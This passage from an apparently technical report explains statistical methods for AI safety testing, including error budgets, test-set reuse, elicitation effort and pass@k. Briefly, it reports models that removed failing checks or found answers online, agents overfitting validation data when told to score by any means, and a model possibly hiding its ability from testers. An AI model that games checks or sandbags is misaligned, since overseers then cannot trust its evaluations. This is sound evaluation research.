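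The table applies this list at a = 0.05 to a 1% limit on harmful responses, with no failures allowed. The last column is for a good checkpoint, with a true harmful response rate of 0.1%.

| Checkpoint | Level | Clean prompts needed | Chance that a good checkpoint passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 348 | 71% |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 486 | 61% |
| 5th | 0.0012 | 668 | 51% |
| 12th | 0.00021 | 843 | 43% |
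| 100th | 0.000003 | 1,265 | 28% |

Testing twelve checkpoints this way takes 8,154 responses. That is about a quarter more than the 6,552 a developer would need with a Bonferroni correction, which it could use if it knew in advance that there would be exactly twelve checkpoints.

Other lists work too, as long as the developer fixes them in advance. A developer that expects about a dozen checkpoints could divide 4% equally among the first twelve, which requires 568 clean prompts per checkpoint, and keep 1% for any that come later. It should avoid assigning the largest levels to early checkpoints that it would never release.

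### Earning back part of the budget

A list of significance thresholds fixed in advance gets stricter as testing continues, whatever the results are. In *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) simulated 1,000 tests and found that such a list detected fewer than 20% of the real effects. They review methods that control the false discovery rate instead, which can detect more because each positive result allows looser thresholds in later tests.

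Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed the first of these methods, alpha-investing, in 2008. The developer starts with an error budget, which shrinks with each test and grows with each rejection. Rejections can add to the budget because the FDR is the expected share of positives that are false, so having more positives leaves room for more false ones.

LORD sets each test's level according to when the earlier positives occurred. In an improved version, LORD++, the developer spreads a starting amount w over all future tests, using a list of fractions that add up to 1. The first positive adds a − w and each later one adds a, and the developer spreads each added amount over the tests that follow in the same way. The first added amount is smaller because the FDR formula divides by 1 both when there are no positives and when there is one.

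Suppose a is 5%, w is 2.5% and the fractions are 6/(π²t²). The first checkpoint is tested at a level of 1.5%. If the developer clears the third and seventh checkpoints, the eighth is tested at 3.1%, compared with 0.02% if the developer had cleared none. If the developer then clears no more checkpoints before the twelfth, the twelfth is tested at 0.15%, about seven times its level on the fixed list.

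*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced an adaptive version of LORD. Tests with p-values up to a cutoff, usually 0.5, don't use any of the error budget, so only clearly unpromising tests reduce it. In return, each positive result adds less to the budget. With that cutoff and a = 5%, each positive after the first adds 2.5% instead of 5%, according to the formula in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018). Another method, ADDIS, ignores very large p-values, which should suit safety tests in which many checkpoints are far above the limit.

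In the simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON had more power than LORD++ when more than about 5% of the null hypotheses were false. When half were false, SAFFRON's significance levels were close to those of uncorrected testing, and some were above 5%. That is acceptable for tracking which behaviours changed during training, but in release decisions, a run of strong clearances could allow a later checkpoint to pass on weak evidence.

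The original proofs that these methods control the FDR assumed independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extended the guarantees to positive, local dependence, where results may be related to recent ones but not to distant ones. When all checkpoints answer the same prompts, their results are related throughout the run, so this extension does not obviously cover them. If each checkpoint gets fresh prompts, each p-value is valid given the earlier decisions, which is enough to control a similar error rate: the expected number of false positives divided by the expected number of positives, with zero positives counted as one.

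### Looking at a test before it is finished

Developers also watch a single test as its results come in. A checkpoint passes against the 1% limit at the 5% level if it gives no harmful responses to 299 prompts, at most one to 473, or at most two to 628. A checkpoint exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests alone. If the developer starts with 299 prompts, continues to 473 if the checkpoint fails, and then to 628 if it fails again, that chance rises to 9.3%.

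An ordinary 95% confidence interval fails in the same way, because its guarantee assumes that the sample size was chosen beforehand. The measured rate fluctuates as data accumulate, so a developer that stops as soon as the interval falls below the limit will tend to stop when chance has made the measured rate too low.

A betting test, which updates an e-value after every response, lets the developer check the results at any time. Suppose a bettor stakes one dollar on the checkpoint's rate of harmful responses being 0.1% rather than 1%. Each harmless response multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or more, then by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long the betting continues. The developer can clear the checkpoint as soon as the money reaches that amount.

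| Harmful responses so far | Prompts needed, size fixed in advance | Prompts needed, betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

The betting test needs more prompts in every row, but the developer can stop at whichever row it reaches first.

A confidence sequence uses betting tests to produce an interval for the true rate after each response. The developer tests every possible rate and keeps those that have not yet been rejected. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate.

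Betting tests also work with an error budget. The twelfth checkpoint on the list above has a level of 0.00021, so the bettor has to reach about 4,700 dollars instead of 20. That takes 936 clean prompts, compared with 843 for a fixed-size test.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies the idea to rankings of models that answer the same items. For every pair of models, the method places two bets, one on each model to outscore the other. For each possible ordering of the models, including ties, it then averages the money from the bets that should lose or break even if that ordering is right. Once the average reaches 20 dollars, it discards the ordering for good. It reports only what the remaining orderings agree on. Averaging is valid no matter how the models' scores are correlated.

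A simulation compared six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked their ranking 200 times in each run. Ordinary rank intervals with Holm's correction were wrong at least once in 30% of runs using one standard paired test and 51% using another. The new method was wrong in 1.6% of runs. With one planned check, the ordinary intervals were wrong in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated checks caused the higher error rates.

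They also tested the method on the results of 395 real language models. It needed only 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation to establish whether each model was in the top three, because most models were far from the boundary. The twenty best models were much harder to separate. Halfway through each benchmark, the method had established half of the true differences between them on MMLU and almost none on ARC-Challenge, a smaller set of science questions. Checkpoints from one training run are probably more like those twenty than like the full 395.

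The method allows developers to look at results often, and it lost little power when they looked only once. At a single planned look halfway through, it did as well as or better than the strongest ordinary method on five of six benchmarks, though ordinary methods establish more at early looks. The method requires a random order of items and a list of models fixed in advance, so it does not cover checkpoints that training has yet to produce.

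### How test items leak without training on them

All these methods need valid p-values, and a p-value is valid only if the test items had no influence on the variant. A developer that tests every checkpoint on the same 400 requests, and uses the results to adjust the next one, breaks this condition even if it never trains on the requests. Each score carries a little information about those particular requests, which builds up in later checkpoints as the developer acts on the scores.

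*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor can use scores alone to do well on a hidden test without getting better at the task. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the competitor submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote on each question. Each sheet kept is right slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 400 questions and 100 random sheets, the combined sheet will score about 61%, but it would score 50% on new questions.

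The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated data with random labels, half for training and half for testing. They picked variables that seemed to predict the label in both halves and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the 10,000 test examples, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

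**The Ladder.** Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a score only when it is a clear improvement. Whoever holds the test set follows these steps:

1. Choose a step size, and start with no recorded best.
2. Measure each new variant's error rate on the hidden items.
3. If it is lower than the recorded best by more than the step, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step, and record it as the new best.
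4. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

The recorded best score can improve only about 1/step times, so there are relatively few possible sequences of announcements. Each sequence leads to one set of variants, so a union bound can cover them all. With n items and k submissions, the error in the announced best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the competitor does. If the competitor sees every score, the error can grow as √(k/n).

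This guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. The formula requires about 40,000 items to keep the total error to at most ten points with 95% probability, given 100 submissions and a step of five points. Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version, in which a variant must improve by one standard error of the difference. It withstood their attack on 4,000 hidden labels, and it barely changed the ranking when they applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. They describe its significance test as mainly heuristic.

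Using several accounts weakens the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five teams at one company that query the same test set and share what they learn are in effect one participant with five accounts.

**The reusable holdout.** Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, answers every query instead of announcing only records. It uses a training set that the developer can inspect freely and a holdout set that it cannot see:

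1. Set a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget of corrections.
2. For each variant, compare its average score on the two sets.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, with some noise added, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the training and holdout scores agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout set from Thresholdout. The noise it adds keeps any single item from having much effect on the answers. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items if few answers need correcting. In the test with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting that had produced 63% accuracy.

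But for 100 queries, ten corrections and errors of at most ten points, the proof requires a holdout set of about 14 million items. The experiment used 10,000 items and settings looser than the proof allows. According to the paper, the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

**Several scores at once.** Safety tests usually produce several scores, such as the rate of harmful responses in each of seven languages and a measure of helpfulness. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because a variant that sets no overall record may still be the best under another weighting of the scores. In the worst case, the number of test items needed grows with log k if the number of scores is fixed, but with √k if the number of scores grows in proportion to log k.

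Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack similar to Blum and Hardt's on stored results from four language model benchmarks. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. In 95% of trials, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items. This happened in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. The attacker made thousands of submissions designed to extract information, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development does the same harm.

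### How much harm reuse has done

For years, reusing test sets did less damage than theory had led people to fear. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. That year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Scores fell, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason, which is that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder.

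Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 small and medium-sized models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 training configurations, then picked the best by validation score and, separately, the best by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the score on every task, but usually by less than the variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

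On the CIFAR-10 image task, the two choices gave equal test scores in 48% of runs, almost always because they picked the same configuration. On MRPC, a small language task, the scores were equal in only 13% of runs, and the inflation was larger relative to the noise. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test sets if they report it. That may be reasonable for a ranking, where every model gets a similar boost, but it doesn't help a developer that has to show that one model is below a fixed limit.

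AI agents that do machine learning research can query a test set far more often than people do. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts on each. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to scores on held-out data. The agents did just as well when told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder.

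One-bit feedback also gives a usable guarantee. On the classification tasks, which each had at least 5,000 validation examples, the margins of error were between 0.6 and 2.5 points with 50 queries and at most seven improvements. With 400 examples, the paper's basic formula gives margins of 8 to 17 points, which are too wide for most safety limits.

But when the agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise their scores by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To detect this overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave a new agent a description of the method in at most 128 tokens (fragments of words), without the validation data, and asked it to reproduce the result. The new agent fell short of the original result for all 38 overfitted checkpoints and for only 6 of the other 64.

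Prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a prompt repeatedly to raise a score, lose more of their gains on new examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. The gain fell from 2.9 points to 2.6 on MMLU and from 15.0 to 8.9 on the other benchmarks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned prompts on only 24 tasks. The average score on 500 new tasks still rose from 0.702 to 0.781, but this was a smaller gain than on the original 24. The study attributes the difference to choosing prompts on a small sample with a noisy grader.

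Testing on new items from the same source can miss some failures to generalise. *TextReg* (2026) points out that an optimised prompt may do well on such items but worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often because it has accumulated narrow instructions.

Safety testing tends to resemble the bad cases more than the reassuring ones, because the test sets are often small, developers read the failures and fix them, and a shift of two points can decide whether a model passes. The good record of large public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about safety tests.

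### Three sets of test items

A developer can handle most of this by randomly dividing its prompts into three sets before development starts. The numbers below are again for a 1% limit with no failures allowed.

| Set | What the developer sees | Use | When to retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Everything | Building and tuning variants | When two variants in a row do well on it but fail the gate |
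| Gate | Only "pass" or "fail" | Up to twelve serious candidates | After the first pass or the twelfth query, or if anyone on the team sees its contents |
| Release | Nothing until the final test | One test of one finished candidate | After that test, whatever the result |

The gate can safely reuse the same prompts because its results reveal so little about them. Until a candidate passes, every result is "fail", so the only possible history before each test is a run of fails. The gate prompts therefore cannot have influenced the choice of the next candidate, and an ordinary Bonferroni correction for twelve tests is valid. One set of 546 prompts is enough for all twelve candidates.

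If the developer kept using the gate after a pass, the first eleven queries could produce 2,048 different sequences of results. The twelfth candidate would then need 1,304 clean prompts, by the counting argument that Dwork and colleagues use for yes-or-no feedback. Someone outside the development team should run the gate and keep a single count of queries for all teams.

The release set guards against leaks from the gate and gives a score that the search has not inflated. If the developer will only ever make one attempt, 299 clean prompts are enough. If it may try again after a failure, it needs a new release set each time and should treat the attempts as tests on the error-budget list, with 348 prompts for the first and 486 for the second. Developers who expect real users to make quite different requests from those in the development set should draw the release prompts from a source closer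 to real use.

The developer can move retired gate and release prompts into the development set, where they are still useful for finding faults. A cycle that ends in a first release attempt uses up 894 prompts, so the developer has to keep writing or collecting new ones as long as it releases models.

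## Counting elicitation attempts

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to measure what a determined person could get a model to do, which may be much more than it does when first asked. Developers therefore make many elicitation attempts, trying different prompts, tools, extra samples and sometimes further training. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would do the same, so developers often need to know the best result reachable with a given amount of effort. Making a single attempt would keep the statistics simple but would not measure that result.

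The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a template for company policies called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Under this template, a developer can conclude that a model cannot do a task only after making the kind of elicitation effort that a malicious actor with the model's full weights and code might make. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly requires the tester to stand in for an adversary at least as dangerous as the real one.

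Developers don't always say which adversary they assume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for justifying its elicitation effort. The developer had tied its effort to likely attackers' resources and listed some techniques, but had not said what resources it assumed those attackers had.

### Three targets

| Target | What it measures | Whom it describes |
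|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | How often the model succeeds with a typical prompt | An ordinary user |
| Best fixed setup | How often it succeeds with the prompt and tools that work best overall | A misuser who finds or copies a good setup |
| Success within k tries | The share of tasks on which at least one of k tries succeeds | A misuser who can keep trying and can recognise a success |

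The three can differ widely for the same model. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested language models on many wordings of the same instructions. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first place at 74% on their best wordings but averaged only 17% and 15% over all wordings.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), an older Llama model averaged 29 points with one wording of each request and 55 when only the best of eleven wordings counted for each request. The best wording differed from one request to the next, so no single setup would have scored 55. That figure is the same kind of measure as success within k tries.

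### Success within k tries

Researchers call the third target pass@k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of at least one success in k tries follows the same formula as the familywise error rate, with successes in place of false positives. A model that succeeds on 2% of tries has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries, and a 22% chance in 12. A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic reported success within 30 tries on cybersecurity challenges, while OpenAI reported success within 12. Scores like these can't be compared without adjusting for k.

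The tester has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of tries. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimator. The tester makes n tries at a task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes and calculates

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k tries, drawn from the n, that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 tries, the unbiased estimator gives 51% for k = 30. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the simpler formula gives 45%, but that method is too low on average. If the true rate is 2%, the correct value is 45%. Over many repetitions of the 100 tries, the unbiased estimator would average 45%, while the simpler formula would average about 41%.

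If all 100 tries fail, the estimated success rate is zero, but this does not show that the model is incapable of the task. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.95% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and at that rate the model would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries.

The n tries also have to be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against setting n to the number of test cases that a single program has to pass. By that count, a program that passes nine of ten cases would have a pass@2 of 100%, even though it is wrong.

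### Related tries and unequal tasks

Suppose that on some task, one of ten prompts works 20% of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is 2%, but the chance of a success within 30 tries depends on how the tester uses them:

- Thirty tries with one prompt, picked at random, succeed at least once 10% of the time, because the prompt is usually a useless one.
- Three tries with each of the ten prompts succeed at least once 49% of the time.
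- Thirty tries with a new random prompt each time succeed at least once 45% of the time, as the formula predicts.

The formula also fails when attempts learn from earlier failures, and such attempts usually succeed more often than it predicts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such methods from its predictions, which assume that each attempt is independent of the others. To measure an adaptive method, a tester has to run the whole sequence several times from the start and count how many sequences succeed.

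The average score rises more slowly with additional tries when success rates differ between tasks. If a tenth of the tasks have a success rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is again 2%, but the score cannot exceed 10% however many tries the model gets.

Real tasks vary more smoothly. A common model for their success rates is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the average chance of at least one success under this model. Their result is equivalent to

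1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

Each factor in brackets is the chance that one more try fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors rise towards 1 because a task that has resisted many tries is probably a hard one. With α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, the average rate is 2%:

| Tries per task | Every task has a 2% rate | Rates vary around an average of 2% |
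|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 30 | 45% | 31% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 80% |

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts at mathematics problems and harmful requests. As attempts increased, the chance that all of them failed fell exponentially on each item, but the average over items fell much more slowly because a few items had very low success rates. One small model was an exception because it complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of tries, leaving no hard items to slow the average.

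A developer can use the beta model to predict the results of more tries than it can run. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with k. One method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

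More tries help only someone who can tell which one worked. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that keep generating code until it passes a set of automatic tests. Some wrong code passes, and resampling doesn't make that less likely, so accuracy is limited no matter how many tries the model gets. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten. Someone who breaks into a computer knows that the attempt worked, but a novice with 30 laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may not know which to follow, so pass@30 overstates the danger in the novice's case.

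### How the highest score misleads

Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a dangerous-capability test as the threshold for extra safeguards. It tries 20 setups on 100 tasks, and every setup has a true score of 45%. Each measured score has a standard error of about five points. If the results are independent, the highest score will average about 54%, and at least one setup will reach the threshold about 98% of the time. Scores from setups tested on the same tasks will be correlated, but even at a correlation of 0.5 the highest will average almost 52%.

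This error is a false alarm, which a cautious developer may accept. Developers that take the highest score of any checkpoint accept the same kind of error. But an inflated maximum can also hide danger. If the developer tried 20 setups on its old model and only three on the new one, luck would add about nine points to the old model's top score and four to the new one's, which would hide a real increase of five points.

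Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two ways to bypass a model's refusals. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second was scored on one response. A request that succeeds on only 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the gap is poor evidence that the first method is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests 50 times each on one older model, 83% of them succeeded at least once.

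Weak elicitation makes the highest score too low, and the only remedy is to try harder or find more skilled testers. If a skilled team could reach 65% and the developer's best setup reaches 45%, testing on more tasks will only measure the 45% more precisely. A correction for multiple testing would make the problem worse by raising the threshold for an alarm. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is a claim about one testing configuration. It cites an observation by the safety group Apollo Research that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation.

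### Searching on one set of tasks and measuring on another

To handle noise more simply, the developer can try all 20 setups on the 100 search tasks, pick the best and rerun only that one on fresh tasks. If its true score is 45%, it will average 45% on the rerun, however lucky it was in the search. On 300 fresh tasks, it will reach 50% only about 5% of the time. As with a single release candidate, the developer doesn't need to correct for the search.

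The search may still pick the wrong setup. If one setup has a true score of 60% and the other 19 have 45%, the better one will score highest in about 85% of searches, assuming independent results. Rerunning the best three would make a miss less likely, but it would require more tests and somewhat increase the risk of a false alarm.

METR (2024) recommended doing elicitation on development tasks before a final run on test tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

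Those percentages work badly for small tests, and dangerous-capability tests are often small. With 40 tasks, they leave 8 to 12 for the final evaluation, and a score near 50% on ten tasks has a margin of error of about ±31 points. The guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and the absolute number of items as more important. A developer with few tasks may do better to use a small share for the search and keep most of them for the final measurement.

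The rerun also has to measure the quantity the developer wants to know. To estimate the chance of success within 30 tries, the developer should give the chosen method 30 tries at each fresh task. The result describes the best method the developer found, and someone else may find a better one.

### What a failed attempt is worth

When elicitation fails, the model may be unable to do the task, or the testers may not have been good enough. Kaur shows how to weigh these explanations. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure succeeds on a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on a safe one. If n independent runs all fail, the likelihood ratio is

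[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

This is how likely the failures are with a dangerous model, relative to a safe one. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. These two rows from Kaur's table, with the ratios added, use invented rates:

| Procedure | Failed campaigns | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Evidence of safety |
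|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates dangerous from safe models | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| Succeeds on almost any model | 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 2.92 bits |

Someone who initially thought the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe would put the chance of danger at 10% after the single failure in the first row. Five failures of the second procedure are slightly weaker evidence of safety, although that procedure succeeds just as often on dangerous models. A weak team that would succeed on 5% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones learns almost nothing from a failure, because the failure's likelihood ratio is 0.96.

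Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, those prompts are not independent trials. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different tester or random seed and without any knowledge from the first campaign.

To estimate q₁, the developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their procedures succeed on them. The estimate takes more than a few campaigns, because even ten successes in ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that q₁ is above 74%. With q₁ at 74% and q₀ at 10%, one failure on the real model would divide the odds of danger by about 3.5 instead of 9. The estimate will be too high if the tested model recognises the test and hides its ability, since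 the procedure would then succeed less often on it than on the control.

### Whether to correct for the number of attempts

On the precautionary view, one confirmed success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. A working cyberattack is just as real if the model failed 9,999 times before writing it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", separate from any claim about rates. The view is also consistent with what Vaccaro and colleagues advise, which is to correct leniently for multiple comparisons when testing for danger.

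In a large elicitation campaign, an automatic grader with a small error rate will report successes even if every attempt failed. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, 10,000 failed attempts will produce about 100 apparent successes. The problem is worse if a task counts as solved when any one of several tries passes. With 30 tries per task and independent errors, about 26% of the tasks that the model cannot do will appear solved.

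Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on a measured success rate:

measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here, t is the share of real successes that the grader catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With a true success rate of 0.1%, t = 90% and f = 1%, the measured rate is 1.09%. In 10,000 attempts, the grader would flag about 109, and only nine of those would be real successes.

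The formula also shows how a grader can create false differences between models. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of error on each model.

Checking the grader against human judgements is standard advice, but a small check cannot rule out an error rate that matters here. If people review 200 failures and the grader marked none of them as successes, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 false successes in 10,000 failed attempts. As with a harm rate, showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995 failures with none marked as successes.

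It is usually easier to have experts read every flagged response. If they wrongly accept 1% of false flags, the 100 false flags in the example shrink to about one. Running the same grader again would help much less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. The reviewers should also look for shortcuts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions models that found answers online or removed the checks they were failing. The developer can then rerun the setups that produced the remaining successes, although a rare success may take many tries to reproduce.

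With this confirmation step, the developer does not need to divide its significance level by 10,000 to conclude that the model is capable of the task. A claim about how often the model succeeds still needs fresh tasks. The reviewers will also not see the one in ten real successes that the grader missed, and finding them among almost 9,900 unflagged attempts would take far more reading. The developer should therefore set the grader to flag doubtful cases, since reviewers can discard any false successes.

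## Judging the variant that was selected

The variant with the lowest measured harm rate is usually less safe than it looked. One cause is the winner's curse, the bias that comes from picking the lowest of several noisy measurements. Measuring the selected variant again on fresh data removes this bias. Another cause is that the test misses some harmful behavior, which adding more prompts of the same kind does not fix.

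### How far luck lowers the winning score

Suppose 20 variants all have a true harm rate of 5%, and each answers 500 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or 0.975 percentage points. To work out how low the lowest rate will be, split each variant's error into a part that all the variants share, such as an unusually easy set of prompts, and a part of its own. If the errors are roughly normal and every pair of variants has correlation ρ, the measured rate of variant i, in percent, is

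5 + 0.975 × [√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ]

where Z and all the Eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Z moves every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which variant wins, and it averages zero. The winner is the variant with the lowest Eᵢ.

The chance that m standard normal variables all fall below z is Φ(z)^m, where Φ is the normal cumulative probability. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest, whose average is

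e(m) = ∫ z × m × Φ(z)^(m − 1) × φ(z) dz

where φ is the normal density. For m = 20 this comes to 1.867. By symmetry, the lowest of 20 averages −1.867, so

average lowest rate = 5 − 1.867 × 0.975 × √(1 − ρ)

With independent results, the winner's measured rate averages about 3.2%. At a correlation of 0.75, the last factor is 0.5 and the average is about 4.1%. Replacing 1.867 with the value for other numbers of variants gives:

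| Variants tested | Winner's average measured rate, independent results | With correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score does not account for this. *Inference conditional on selection*, a 2026 review, explains that such an interval has the right coverage only for a candidate chosen in advance. In this example, with independent results, the interval contains the true 5% only if none of the 20 scores falls more than 1.96 standard errors below it. The chance of that is 0.975^20, or about 60%, instead of the intended 95%.

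The size of the problem depends heavily on the correlation between variants, which is easy to measure wrongly. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between versions was 0.90. But the versions were ranked by the plain average of their two benchmark scores, and for that average the correlation was only 0.46. The smaller benchmark, with 1,319 mathematics problems, produced about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions were much less correlated on that benchmark.

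In the example with 20 variants, the winner would average 4.4% if the correlation were 0.90 and 3.7% if it were 0.46. A safety score that averages over policy areas of very different sizes has the same weakness. The correlation also depends on what the developer treats as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subject areas instead of single questions, the correlation of the averaged score rose to 0.92.

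### Measuring the winner again

As with elicitation setups, the simplest remedy is to test the selected variant again on fresh data. Testing it on 500 new prompts adds only 500 responses to the 10,000 used in the search, and the new score will average 5%.

Developers can undermine this remedy in small ways. Averaging the two scores restores half the exaggeration, giving about 4.1%. A developer that turns to the runner-up because the new score is disappointing is selecting on the fresh data too. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is almost two points either way, so a developer that needs a precise figure should use more of its prompts for the final measurement and fewer for the search.

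Fresh data may be unavailable, for example when experts have to write each task or when an auditor has only the results of a finished test. Several methods then try to correct the original score:

| Method | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated splits | The question is how well a way of selecting performs | Does not measure the particular variant released |
| Inference conditional on selection | The winner is far ahead | Extremely wide intervals when scores are close |
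| Shrinkage | There are many similar variants | Hides a variant that really is different |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | Several variants are nearly tied on a few hundred items | Corrects the average error but gives no safe upper limit |

None of these is as good as fresh data for clearing a model. They are more useful for internal comparisons and interpreting other people's results.

### Scoring the procedure instead of the winner

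A developer with 500 prompts and 20 sets of answers, one per variant, can randomly split the prompts in half, pick the best variant on one half and score it on the other. Averaging the results over many random splits makes the estimate less dependent on any one split. In the example, the average would again be 5%. But the variant picked differs from split to split, so the average measures the performance of the selection method, not of the variant the developer will release.

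Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that this is often the better thing to measure. Suppose a developer runs a program that searches for good prompts. One possible question is how well the prompt that scored highest on the search data did there. A different one is how well the whole procedure works, if someone reruns the search with the same budget and uses whatever prompt it returns on new tasks. With a budget B, the target is

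θ(B) = average score on a new task of the prompt that a search with budget B returns

where the average covers the search data, the program's own randomness and the new task. The highest score from one search tends to exceed this figure.

Their method, SIREN, starts once the search has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of prompts from the search, and collect a separate pool of test items.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
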